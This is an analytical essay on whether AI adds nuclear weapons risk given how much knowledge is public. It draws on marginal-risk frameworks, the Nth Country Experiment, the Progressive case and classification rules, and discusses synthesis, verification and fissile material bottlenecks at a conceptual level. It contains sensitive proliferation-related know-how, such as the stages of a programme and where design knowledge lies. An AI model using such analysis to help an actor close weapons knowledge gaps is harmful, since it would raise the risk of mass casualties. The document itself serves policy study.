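# Does the public availability of nuclear weapons knowledge mean that AI assistance adds no risk?

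## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

A nuclear weapon takes its energy from splitting atoms of uranium or plutonium. The basic physics was never much of a secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that physicists all over the world knew about chain reactions, and the general idea of enriching uranium, well before the United States bombed Hiroshima in 1945. Since then, governments have declassified reports, and scientists, inventors and historians have added textbooks, journal papers, patents and accounts of particular programmes. All of this belongs to the open literature, which is everything on the subject that anyone can lawfully obtain and read.

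Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text and can explain much of it. Some people worry that these models could help someone make a nuclear weapon. Others reply that they add no danger, because a chatbot provides only what the same person could find in a good library. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, holds a strong version of this view. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, runs a classifier (a program that screens conversations) to stop Claude from helping with nuclear weapons. By the AI Now Institute's account, Khlaaf regards the promise behind it as "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, and that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is irrelevant.

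Whether the reply is right depends partly on how people make nuclear weapons and partly on what "adds no danger" means.

### The stages of a weapons programme

Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. A weapons programme begins with a political decision, which is not always final. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use the political scientist Vipin Narang's classification of the strategies states follow. Some states hedge, building up nuclear skill and industry under a civilian label while they put off the decision. Some hide, working on a weapon in secret. Others sprint, working as fast as they can without much concern for who notices. A state may change strategy as its fear of discovery rises or falls.

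The technical tasks follow the decision to build a weapon. Good Authority's explainer on Iran's programme, *US bombs Iran over nuclear fears but was a weapon imminent*, lists three: producing weapons-grade fuel, making a workable device, and having a system to deliver it.

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. Most enrichment plants today use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that operators run in large numbers. The US Congressional Research Service explains that the same machines can produce low-enriched uranium for power reactors and highly enriched uranium for weapons, which is why a civilian enrichment plant worries neighbouring countries. Reactors create plutonium in their fuel, and a chemical plant then has to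 extract it.

Weaponisation is the work of turning fissile material into a working, deliverable weapon. Allison and Herzog consider it difficult to observe because people can do it in small or dispersed laboratories, whereas producing fissile material requires large plants or releases detectable emissions. Monitoring has therefore long focused on the material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for it at civilian sites, and intelligence services look for undeclared sites. The last stage is delivery. A government that wants to deter an enemy needs a weapon that a missile or aircraft can carry, but a terrorist group may not.

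Fissile material also takes most of the money, at least if the first programme is a guide. The United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, by the end of 1945. According to Wellerstein, some 80% went on the plants that made fissile material and 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The table in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* has the same site totals: $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, $390 million for Hanford, which made plutonium, and $74 million for Los Alamos. Nearly three quarters of all spending went on building plant rather than running it. Wellerstein concludes that the project was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of research, and thinks the German wartime effort got nowhere near a bomb mainly because it never reached the industrial stage.

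These figures would not carry over to a later programme with one method and a working example to follow, because the Americans were in a hurry and built several kinds of enrichment plant side by side. More importantly, the figures do not separate spending on materials from spending on knowledge. Official accounts left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how that went into the plants, which Wellerstein considers "the really hard stuff". A state that wants to make its own fissile material therefore needs a great deal of knowledge as well as money and concrete.

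A terrorist group cannot build an enrichment industry, so it would have to steal, buy or be given the material. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) found that states control almost all nuclear weapons, weapons-usable material and design expertise. A group could therefore attack with a nuclear weapon only if a state was complicit, failed to maintain its controls, or collapsed. The report's committee knew of no terrorist group that had acquired a nuclear weapon or improvised nuclear device in the fifteen years since an earlier US commission reported on the threat, though Al Qaeda had shown interest. The committee expected no imminent nuclear attack by terrorists, but worried that technical information online could encourage groups to seek material. That would affect a group's decision to pursue a weapon rather than the engineering.

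### Added risk, for whom and compared with what

The danger that a new tool adds is called its marginal risk. The standard account of marginal risk in the AI debate comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which addresses the related question of whether it is dangerous to release general-purpose AI models that anyone can download and modify. The paper defines the marginal risk of these models as the extent to which they increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or pre-existing technologies, such as web search. Its first example is from biology. Language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the internet offers that information too. Two researchers who don't specify what they are comparing the models with can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same fact.

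Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework of six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then the risk that exists without the models, and then the defences already in place. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that the models add risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier analyses of misuse, none of which concerned nuclear weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They stressed that the gaps did not prove those analyses wrong, but meant that the analyses did not show on their own that the models had increased the risk. Likewise, a lack of evidence for added risk does not by itself show that there is none.

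One can write the idea as a subtraction:

*marginal risk = risk of the harm from this actor with AI − risk of the same harm from the same actor at the baseline*

The baseline is what the actor could achieve without the tool. "AI adds risk" and "AI adds no risk" are both incomplete claims unless they specify an actor, a baseline and a harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends describing a trial by naming the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the counterfactual. Such trials measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance that AI causes. Uplift is only one part of marginal risk. A student who answers more physics questions correctly with a chatbot has gained uplift, but the danger to the world grows only if someone with harmful aims gains in the same way and the gain brings them closer to causing the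 harm.

Company policies sometimes specify the actor, the baseline and the harm. One threshold that appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The actor is a non-expert, the baseline is "other publicly available research or tools", and the harm is that this person can reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The threshold doesn't define how much uplift would count as "material". The baseline is also unclear. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) discusses very similar wording in Amazon's safety framework and notes that existing tools might include other companies' AI models. Developers also use thresholds differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that some treat them as a signal to stop and others as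 a signal to strengthen protections, which makes it hard for outsiders to understand the risks.

The choice of baseline can change the answer. Williams and colleagues list several in use, including the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The abstract of *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes baselines without modern AI from baselines that include the riskiest models already available. It warns that under the second kind, each new model can look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five successive models raises a group's chance of completing some task by one percentage point. The fifth model adds one point compared with its predecessor and five points compared with a world without AI.

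If the claim rests on libraries and published books, its baseline has to be what an actor could do with search engines, libraries and hired experts. The claim that other chatbots already give the same answers is a different one, and it could be true even if the first chatbot had added a great deal to what an actor could do.

### Two arguments for the claim

People who think AI adds no nuclear risk usually have one of two arguments in mind, and often both at once. The "already public" argument goes like this:

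1. The information needed to make a nuclear weapon is in the open literature.
2. An AI system can only repeat what is in the open literature.
3. Therefore AI adds no risk.

The "materials are the obstacle" argument has different premises:

1. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material.
2. What keeps people from getting fissile material is its cost, the industry it takes to make it, and the guards and inspectors around it. It is not a lack of knowledge.
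3. AI supplies knowledge and nothing else.
4. Therefore AI adds no risk.

The claim that nuclear weapons information is public is easily confused with the claim that access to nuclear material is the main bottleneck, because the first can be used as a reason for the second. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, think a modern weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that a group might manage a crude device with public information. They infer from this that access to material is the main bottleneck.

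The arguments are logically independent, though. If historians showed that the open literature lacks something essential, the first argument would lose its first premise and the second would be unaffected. If AI turned out to help a government build enrichment plants, the second would be weakened, but the first could still hold if the government could have found the same help in print. Each premise also has its own body of evidence. The usual evidence for the first is the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which the US government had young physicists attempt a weapon design from public sources. Critics tend to point to tacit knowledge, the skill that comes with practice and that written instructions do not convey. Premises about what AI can do are the most likely to become outdated, and Allison and Herzog already dispute them. They expect that language models may soon do the work of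 some of the skilled staff a programme has traditionally needed.

Even if both premises of the "already public" argument are true, its conclusion does not follow. Someone could read a published piece of information, but a given person might not find it, recognise it as relevant, combine it with pieces from other sources, or know whether the result was right. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that whoever could use the information could also find, combine and check it unaided. People in this debate call finding and combining the information "synthesis" and checking the result "verification".

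The extra premise is quite plausible for some actors. A state weapons laboratory employs people who know the literature, can tell a sound source from a mistaken one, and have colleagues to catch their errors. The premise is much less plausible for a self-taught amateur, because someone who cannot follow two conflicting books has no way to choose between them. Lackner and Kara give an example from a related area. Much information about civilian nuclear facilities is public, but it is too extensive and too technical for most hostile people to draw useful conclusions from it without a machine's help. Some of the experts they consulted objected to the baseline, because software could already sift large amounts of data before the latest AI models appeared.

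Kapoor and colleagues considered a similar question about open AI models. People with the skill had long been able to make fake sexual images of others with ordinary photo-editing software, yet they judged the marginal risk of open models considerable because people without that skill could now do it easily. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had automated tools. Neither case settles the question for nuclear weapons, where the physical obstacles are far greater, but together they show that AI can add either considerable or little risk when a harm was already possible.

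The claim is probably strongest when it combines both arguments. It would then be true if every relevant actor either could do all the reading and checking themselves or could not get or make fissile material whatever they knew. Experienced weapons states belong in the first group, and most terrorists presumably belong in the second. The actors who would make the claim false have a real prospect of fissile material but too little expertise to manage alone. A government starting a programme with few trained people might be one, as might a group that benefits from one of the state failures the National Academies committee described. For a government, AI would also add risk if it led to a bomb some years sooner or made the programme easier to hide.

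### "No added risk" and "little added risk"

The claim that AI adds no risk is true only if the risk is the same with AI as without it, for every actor and every harm. A single actor whom AI brings closer to a weapon is therefore enough to refute it. The claim that AI adds little risk can still be true despite several such cases, and is false only if together they add a lot of risk.

Most experts who play down the danger make the second claim. Lackner and Kara report general agreement at their workshops that AI would mostly enhance and accelerate what attackers can already do, with some uncertainty about how much the newest models add. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' safety body, funded those workshops. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) identifies material, not knowledge, as the principal bottleneck, but still calls AI a possible "accelerant" of existing threats. Kapoor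 and colleagues, writing about other kinds of misuse and the models of early 2024, called the evidence for marginal risk weak in several areas and asked for more research. Khlaaf's remark that the classifier is moot comes closer to the first claim.

One reason not to treat the two claims as interchangeable is the size of the harm. Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, and a nuclear explosion in a city is bad enough that a very small increase in its likelihood could matter. A small added risk is therefore not necessarily negligible, and anyone who argues that it is negligible has to say how small it is, for which actor, and against what baseline.

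## How much is public, and how far has anyone got with public sources alone?

The biggest release of nuclear weapons information was the bombing of Hiroshima. Until August 1945, a physicist outside the Manhattan Project could not be sure that a bomb would work. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project, testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was that the bomb went off, and that scientists around the world learned more from this than from anything else they could be told (quoted in Burr 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*).

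### From the Smyth Report to Atoms for Peace

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official account of the Manhattan Project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The Smyth Report explained the physics and how the project was organised. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, wanted the report partly to show its scientists what they could discuss in public and what they had to keep secret. Like other official accounts, it left out most of the know-how behind the plants that made the fissile material.

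Congress then created a new legal category of secret, Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. As Wellerstein explains in *Restricted data* (2021), it works differently from every other form of US national security classification. Normally an official decides that a document should be secret, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone produces it until the government removes it from the category. Lawyers call it "born secret". The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy. According to D'Agostino (2021), the reasoning was that the bomb was so singular a threat that keeping it secret required its own law.

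The Atomic Energy Act made nearly all nuclear knowledge secret, which was hard to combine with a nuclear power industry. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that governments share nuclear technology for uses like electricity, medicine and farming. Congress rewrote the Act the following year to give companies and friendly governments access to some of this technology, and the United States declassified a large amount of reactor research. At a UN conference in Geneva in August 1955, scientists from both sides of the Cold War presented about a thousand papers, some on work their governments had kept secret until then.

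The hope was to release peaceful knowledge and withhold military knowledge. According to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book, the boundary between the two proved unstable because people could easily put peaceful nuclear technology to military use. From the 1960s, companies hoping to profit from centrifuges and laser fusion were also doing work that involved some of the most closely guarded secrets. So the open literature grew large, though nobody had decided to publish the means of making a bomb. Most of it concerns reactors, physics and industry, and how useful it is to a weapons programme depends on who is reading it.

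### Arguments over publication

In 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, about how a hydrogen bomb works. (Hydrogen bombs get much of their energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945.) In February the magazine sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government went to court to stop publication.

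Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The magazine argued that anyone diligent could find the same facts, that other countries already had them or could get them, and that publication would expose the false sense of security that secrecy gave the public. The government answered that a core of the article had never appeared in print. It also argued for classification by compilation, the principle that facts that are harmless separately may become dangerous when combined. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, wrote in an affidavit supporting the government that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the manuscript.

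In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) granted the government a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He found ideas in the article that he could not find in the public realm. His other reason would have applied even if all the facts had been public, because it concerned the expertise Morland had needed to tell relevant information from irrelevant and to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. Warren's example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which very few of the magazine's readers could have done.

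Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because making a hydrogen bomb took a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But he feared that a medium-sized country would build one sooner, because the article could be "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had left part of the chain reaction out of their equation, and that for about a year no other physicist noticed. He also argued that the information must be hard to obtain because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first test, but this argument was weaker, since many countries had never tried to build one.

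The injunction lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, wrote a letter to Senator John Glenn identifying published sources for the supposed secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. After a newspaper printed a second letter, by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, the government dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article that November.

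That outcome supports the magazine's claim that the sources existed. But the people at Argonne who identified them were nuclear physicists, far better placed than most of the magazine's readers to know which passages mattered. How much the article gave away is also in dispute. According to a media textbook from Macmillan, none of the articles published in this period, including Morland's, had the precise technical detail needed to design a weapon. Warren had feared a lesser harm, that the article would save time, and no court ever established whether it did.

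The 2006 dispute was over documents that had not been public before. US forces had captured many files in Iraq, and in March the office of John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, began posting them online. Kerr reports in *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist* that several members of Congress had pressed for this. One of them, the Republican Peter Hoekstra, said there were unanswered questions about the fate of Iraq's illicit weapons. The office took no position on the files' accuracy. In April the head of the UN inspection body for Iraq raised concerns about a file on chemical weapons, and officials removed it about a week later. The office suspended the whole site on 2 November, after the *New York Times* reported that some files could help others develop nuclear weapons.

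Accounts differ on what the IAEA did. Cornwell (2006) reported in *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website* that the agency had complained. An IAEA official told Kerr's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, that inspectors had voiced concern internally but not warned Washington before the newspaper published its story.

The argument quickly became partisan. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Access to Saddam-era documents cut* (2006) reported that Republicans said the files were a reminder of how dangerous Saddam Hussein had been, while Democrats called their release a dangerous political ploy. People also disagreed about how much harm the files could do. Experts had told the *New York Times* that the files amounted to a basic guide to building an atom bomb. Secrecy News, a Federation of American Scientists newsletter that usually argues for less secrecy, replied in *NY Times Story Leads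 to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* that people had been saying this for decades, including about the Smyth Report and The Progressive. It said the basics had long been public, and North Korea and Iran were making progress with or without Iraqi files. The newsletter added that the US nuclear regulator had just published a proposal to export bomb-grade uranium to Canada, which the *New York Times* had not reported.

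This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the basic idea of a bomb is secret. It is less convincing for records of a government's own weapons work, which might contain things that no textbook does. Officials had reviewed and cleared the files for release, but their government withdrew them within eight months. Material that is "already public" therefore varies widely, and some of it was released by mistake.

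### The Nth Country Experiment

By then the US government had tried to find out how far someone could get with public sources. In the early 1960s officials worried about the "Nth country", the unknown next state to get the bomb, and President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s. In spring 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two US weapons design laboratories, hired young physicists and asked them to design a nuclear weapon without using any secret information.

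The National Security Archive (2025), a private research group that publishes declassified US records, gives the fullest account of what followed. The first two recruits were David Dobson, from Berkeley, and David Pipkorn, from the University of Illinois. Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined them in the spring of 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for an ordinary job at the laboratory. All three had received their doctorates in 1964 in fields remote from weapons, such as Selden's work on liquid helium. None had training in the specialised physics that weapons designers use, or knew much about reactors.

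The designers were to produce a "credible" design with a "militarily significant" explosive power, which the laboratory never defined. As context, the instructions suggested a weapon that, built in small numbers, would significantly affect a small country's foreign relations. The designers could use any unclassified publication but had to take care to avoid classified information. US law would treat whatever they invented as Restricted Data, so they needed security clearances to know their own results. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that they started in the university library and that publications from the Atoms for Peace programme were a rich source. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which Dobson later called their big advantage over the wartime scientists.

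The laboratory had planned for one year, but the experiment took three. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and submitted the final one in December 1966. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, put the total effort at about three person-years, almost half of which went on the final report and other documentation. The design therefore took roughly a year and a half of one physicist's time. The team chose plutonium and a harder type of weapon than the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, partly because they found the problem more appealing, and admitted that they could have finished the simpler type much sooner. The laboratory's reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that the team's choice was logical for a scientist, but a real government might care more about quick results.

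### What the laboratory supplied

Besides using a library, the designers could ask laboratory staff to carry out computations and experiments for them. They described in writing what they wanted, weapons specialists worked out the results, and an intermediary returned the answers. According to Nautilus, a few of the experiments used real explosives. The designers got the results of the laboratory's computer calculations but not the programs.

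James Frank, the weapons designer who ran the laboratory's side, tried to keep this help from turning into advice. Support staff could use only information and techniques from the open literature, and all communication was in writing so that facial expressions gave nothing away. Staff never volunteered anything. Frank and his co-authors compared themselves to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the other way. The designers later listed possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the literature, so the isolation may have been imperfect, but censors have removed the details.

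Even so, the designers could have a competent laboratory check their ideas and give them answers they could trust, which a library can't do. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of a small state, which would have laboratories and computers of some kind, but not of a person with only books.

Dobson and colleagues record that in April 1967, after the design was final, the laboratory's test group gave the designers the results of an imaginary test of their device. The committee in charge threw a small party, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". Two journalists who interviewed the designers in 2003 reported instead that the designers learned whether the bomb would have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore, when Frank told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The record written at the time deserves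 more weight than a memory from over thirty years later. The two accounts may be compatible if the official results fell short of a plain verdict, but censors have also withheld those results. In either case, the information came too late to improve the design.

### How good was the design?

Frank told officials who attended the designers' briefings that the experiment had been a success, and a 1967 State Department notice described the design as workable. The designers thought it was credible without a test explosion, but saw no way an untested hydrogen bomb could be.

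Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is much more doubtful. He points to Eby and Germain's critique, of which a few sentences survive. The laboratory's own calculations, made with programs that the designers never had, disagreed with theirs, and the reviewers thought the designers' confidence in the weapon's power was unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that there is no evidence that the design was a success, though he cannot say for sure that it was a failure. He guesses that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most, well below Hiroshima's roughly 15. He argues that since the Manhattan Project the hardest part of design has been gaining any confidence that a weapon will work as expected, and that the Americans and Soviets gained it through thousands of test explosions.

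When Wellerstein wrote this, the government had not yet released the 1969 report in which Frank calls the experiment successful. The report is some evidence against him, although "successful" may only mean that the design was credible, not that its predicted power was right. He later said in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes* that the whole point of the experiment was that heavy secrecy would not stop even a country with only three such physicists from designing a weapon. He added that any modern desktop computer would far outperform the machines of the 1960s. Most likely, the design would have exploded with some force and its designers could not have known how much.

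Nobody tried to make the weapon, and there was no nuclear test. The rules excluded engineering, fabrication and the production of plutonium, which Frank regarded as the first major technical problem for a new nuclear state. The designers therefore never had to shape a part or handle dangerous material. The laboratory's staff estimated that plutonium would be the imaginary country's main expense, at around $60 million to build the plants and $10 million a year to run them, with several hundred employees.

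### The student designs

The details of the experiment stayed secret for decades, but in the 1970s two undergraduates, John Aristotle Phillips at Princeton and Dimitri Rotow at Harvard, each designed a bomb on paper from published sources. Newspapers presented their designs as proof that anyone could do it. The designs drew attention partly because Theodore Taylor, a former weapons designer, had co-written a book in 1974 warning that terrorists might steal nuclear material, and had argued that a group could do terrible damage with an explosion far too weak to be useful to an army.

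Taylor's point is a good reason not to judge terrorist designs by military standards, but it doesn't show that the students' designs met even a lower standard. Critics at the time said that neither student could have known whether his design would work. Wellerstein makes the same objection to the Nth Country design, and it applies more strongly to the students because they had no laboratory to run calculations for them. Their papers are evidence that a bright undergraduate could find the general ideas in print.

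### Which actors does this cover?

These episodes support the first premise of the "already public" argument fairly well for a state with capable physicists, working laboratories and a few years to spare, at least for an early type of weapon on paper. The open literature was enough to design from by 1967, and it has grown since. Such a state could also largely find, combine and check the information unaided, which is the argument's extra premise. AI could save a team like Livermore's some part of three person-years, a small gain for a programme that needs several hundred people to make its plutonium. It might save no calendar time if design and production run side by side.

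The case is weaker for a state with few trained people. When someone asked Frank whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not. The laboratory selected its recruits strictly, and he put all three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Nautilus concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon, which goes well beyond what one team of this quality can show. Livermore ran no second team with weaker physicists, or without the laboratory's answers, so the experiment cannot show how much of the result came from the books, how much from the physicists and how much from the people who checked their work. An AI system that made up for weak physicists or missing colleagues would matter most in the cases the experiment left out.

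The episodes are very weak evidence of what terrorists or lone amateurs could do. Selden thought it "certainly possible" for a terrorist group to develop a weapon, but only if its members were very technically savvy and had a lot of resources, and few such groups meet those conditions. The episodes also don't show that useful knowledge of how to make fissile material is public, since Livermore excluded that step and the students never had to do it.

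## What do published sources leave out, and could AI supply it?

The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had expert training and a weapons laboratory to answer their questions, and they did not have to build anything. Even if every fact it needed were in print, a government or group without those advantages would still have to combine the facts, check the results and gain the tacit knowledge that comes with practice. AI could help a great deal with some of this and very little with the rest.

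Some gaps in the open literature result from government classification. US officials decide what to withhold by starting from a list of presumptions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). They generally treat basic science and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material as open, but presume that detailed weapon designs and the details of critical production steps are secret. Other gaps exist because companies keep commercial processes to themselves and engineers seldom publish what they regard as routine.

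An AI system trained only on published text has never seen the missing material, which is Khlaaf's objection to the classifier. But the system might still infer some of that material, as the Livermore physicists did, and how much would depend on its skill in physics. Allison and Herzog wrote in 2025 that models were showing competence at scientific and engineering skills once thought exclusive to human experts, though often narrowly and less reliably than a human researcher. Models have improved considerably since then.

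### Synthesis

US officials accept that combining public facts can add something, and the Code of Federal Regulations gives them two ways to classify such combinations. They can classify by association when two or more unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, amount to a classified statement. They can classify by compilation when a large number of often similar unclassified items are collected, and their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value to justify secrecy. Officials may mark which paragraphs are secret in other classified documents, but they never do this for documents classified by compilation, presumably because no single paragraph would qualify.

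*Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) quotes a 1959 bulletin from the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear programme. The Commission warned that a piece of technical data might be harmless until someone connected it with a particular project. It also warned that one shipping record might show very little, but enough of them together would show how much a plant was handling.

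Arvin Quist, whose job as a classification officer at Oak Ridge was to protect nuclear secrets, thought officials were wrong to classify a collection of public items to which the compiler had added nothing. If such a collection reveals a secret, he argued, at least one of the items should have been secret to begin with, and officials should classify that item instead. He also thought classifying the collection was futile, because an adversary who can get the separate items can compile them too, and that it wasted money and made the whole system less credible. He would not make an exception even for a collection that had taken great effort to assemble. His reasoning is very close to the "already public" argument.

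However, his rule did not cover a compiler who adds substance, for example by using expert judgement to select items or by adding critical comments. He compared this to trade secret law, which protects a company's combination of widely known parts if the combination is unique and gives the company an advantage.

An AI system that only gathers documents faster saves effort, and on Quist's reasoning that matters little, because a serious adversary would have made the effort anyway. This is reasonable for a state with a staff of scientists, but less convincing for a small group that would have given up after a few months. A system that selects sources well, and can explain why one deserves more trust than another, supplies the judgement that Quist regarded as a real addition. The best current models do at least some of both. The classification rules don't measure how much anyone gains from a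 good compilation, though. They are only evidence of what officials believe, and officials can be overcautious.

The nuclear security experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted also worried about synthesis, but their concern was the risk to civilian nuclear facilities. In its January 2026 update, the Forum listed AI's ability to collect and process large amounts of scattered public data as a capability of concern. Attackers could use it to find weaknesses in these facilities with less expertise and fewer resources, and then steal material or sabotage the site. The civilian industry has long been open with the public about safety and operations, which may have posed less risk when people had to request the information and compile it by hand.

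The Forum's update examined the security of materials and facilities rather than weapon design, because the experts pointed out that the risk from weapon design is hard to assess without highly classified information. The Forum still regarded access to material as the main bottleneck. It called its findings preliminary, and they come from expert discussion rather than tests.

The update also weakens the "materials are the obstacle" argument, even though the Frontier Model Forum agrees with its main premise. The argument treats guards and knowledge as separate, but the Forum notes that protecting a site depends partly on limiting what outsiders know about its security. If AI can piece that information together from public records, it also has some effect on the physical obstacle. The size of the effect is unclear, because facilities have several independent layers of security and give their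 most sensitive material the strongest protection.

An older account looked at the making of weapons rather than the theft of material. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, covered large language models and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Ian Stewart identified five areas where a model might contribute:

- brainstorming about production processes
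- giving technical assistance
- writing code to simulate a process
- helping to design parts
- possibly linking the user to manufacturing services

The framework dates from February 2024, and Stewart counted the built-in limitations of the models of the time as one form of protection. That protection has weakened as models have improved, so the list is now more useful as a record of what a specialist expected than as an estimate of the danger. Stewart was already considering more than the repetition of published facts, since only the first area is mainly about synthesising information. Simulation can check a process before anyone builds it, technical assistance could make up for missing experience, and manufacturing services would let a programme pay other people for work it cannot do.

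Of the three obstacles, AI probably lowers synthesis the most, because synthesis consists of reading, comparing and explaining, which language models do well. They can also read many languages and answer a beginner's repeated questions. A state with an established weapons laboratory gains little from this beyond speed. People who could not otherwise have followed the literature gain more, but they are also the least able to tell whether the combined result is right.

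### Verification

The open literature on nuclear weapons contains mistakes. Much of it was written by people who never had access to the secrets and had to guess, and later writers repeat the guesses. In most sciences, errors like these tend to disappear as other researchers test them, but people who know nuclear secrets are not allowed to correct them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone with access to US nuclear secrets who sees an apparent secret in print must not confirm it or comment on its technical accuracy. The stated reason is that a comment can do greater damage by confirming that the information is correct or that it is secret.

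This is one of several official acknowledgements that knowing a statement is true can be worth more than the statement itself. Leaked information does not automatically lose its classification, but the Department of Energy will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. Quist quotes guidance from the US nuclear regulator under which, even when a collection contains only public information, the fact that it is complete for its purpose or represents an official evaluation may be secret. Without knowing that the collection is complete, a reader who has all the information they need may not know they can stop looking.

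AI can do part of this checking. It can compare sources, redo published calculations, and flag numbers that are inconsistent with basic physics. A beginner with two conflicting books can ask which is more plausible and why, and will often get a sensible answer. But if ten books repeat the same wrong guess, a system that learned from them may treat the repetition as corroboration. The beginner also has no independent way to check the system's answers, and errors are hard to spot in fluent writing.

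Some people expect this problem to disappear as AI improves, and mathematics seems to support them. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found it with Claude's help. The proof was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People could therefore know the result was right without trusting Claude or reading all 17 million lines.

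AI has advanced fastest in fields like this, where a computer can check the answer. This is partly because users can rely on the result, and partly because the system can try something, find out at once if it has failed, and try again as often as necessary using few resources. A computer can check a mathematical proof because the proof depends only on its axioms and the rules of logic, which are public and complete.

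The equations of physics are public, and a computer can check whether a calculation follows from them. Checking whether the calculation describes what real materials do in a nuclear explosion takes measurements, and the countries that have made them keep most of them secret. A better AI system would make fewer mistakes in the calculation, but it could not compare the answer with measurements it does not have. A new programme could run its own experiments, though these take time and money and can attract attention.

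Even a government with nuclear test data can find it hard to be sure that a changed warhead will work as intended. From 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, was preparing to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, and considered replacing one hard-to-make material with another. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, computer models at Los Alamos were not yet good enough to show conclusively that the substitute would behave exactly like the original. The Navy preferred the original because it had a record in nuclear tests. A new programme relying on the open literature would not have the results of decades of US testing that Los Alamos could draw on.

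The same case also gives reason to worry. By 2007 improved models had given NNSA greater confidence, and it began developing the substitute, which it planned to certify without a nuclear explosion. Allison and Herzog argue that programmes can increasingly simulate what once required full-scale testing, often with tools that anyone can obtain. They are probably right about the trend, but the American simulations improved in a laboratory that could compare them with real tests. Their success is therefore weak evidence about what a programme could do with the software alone.

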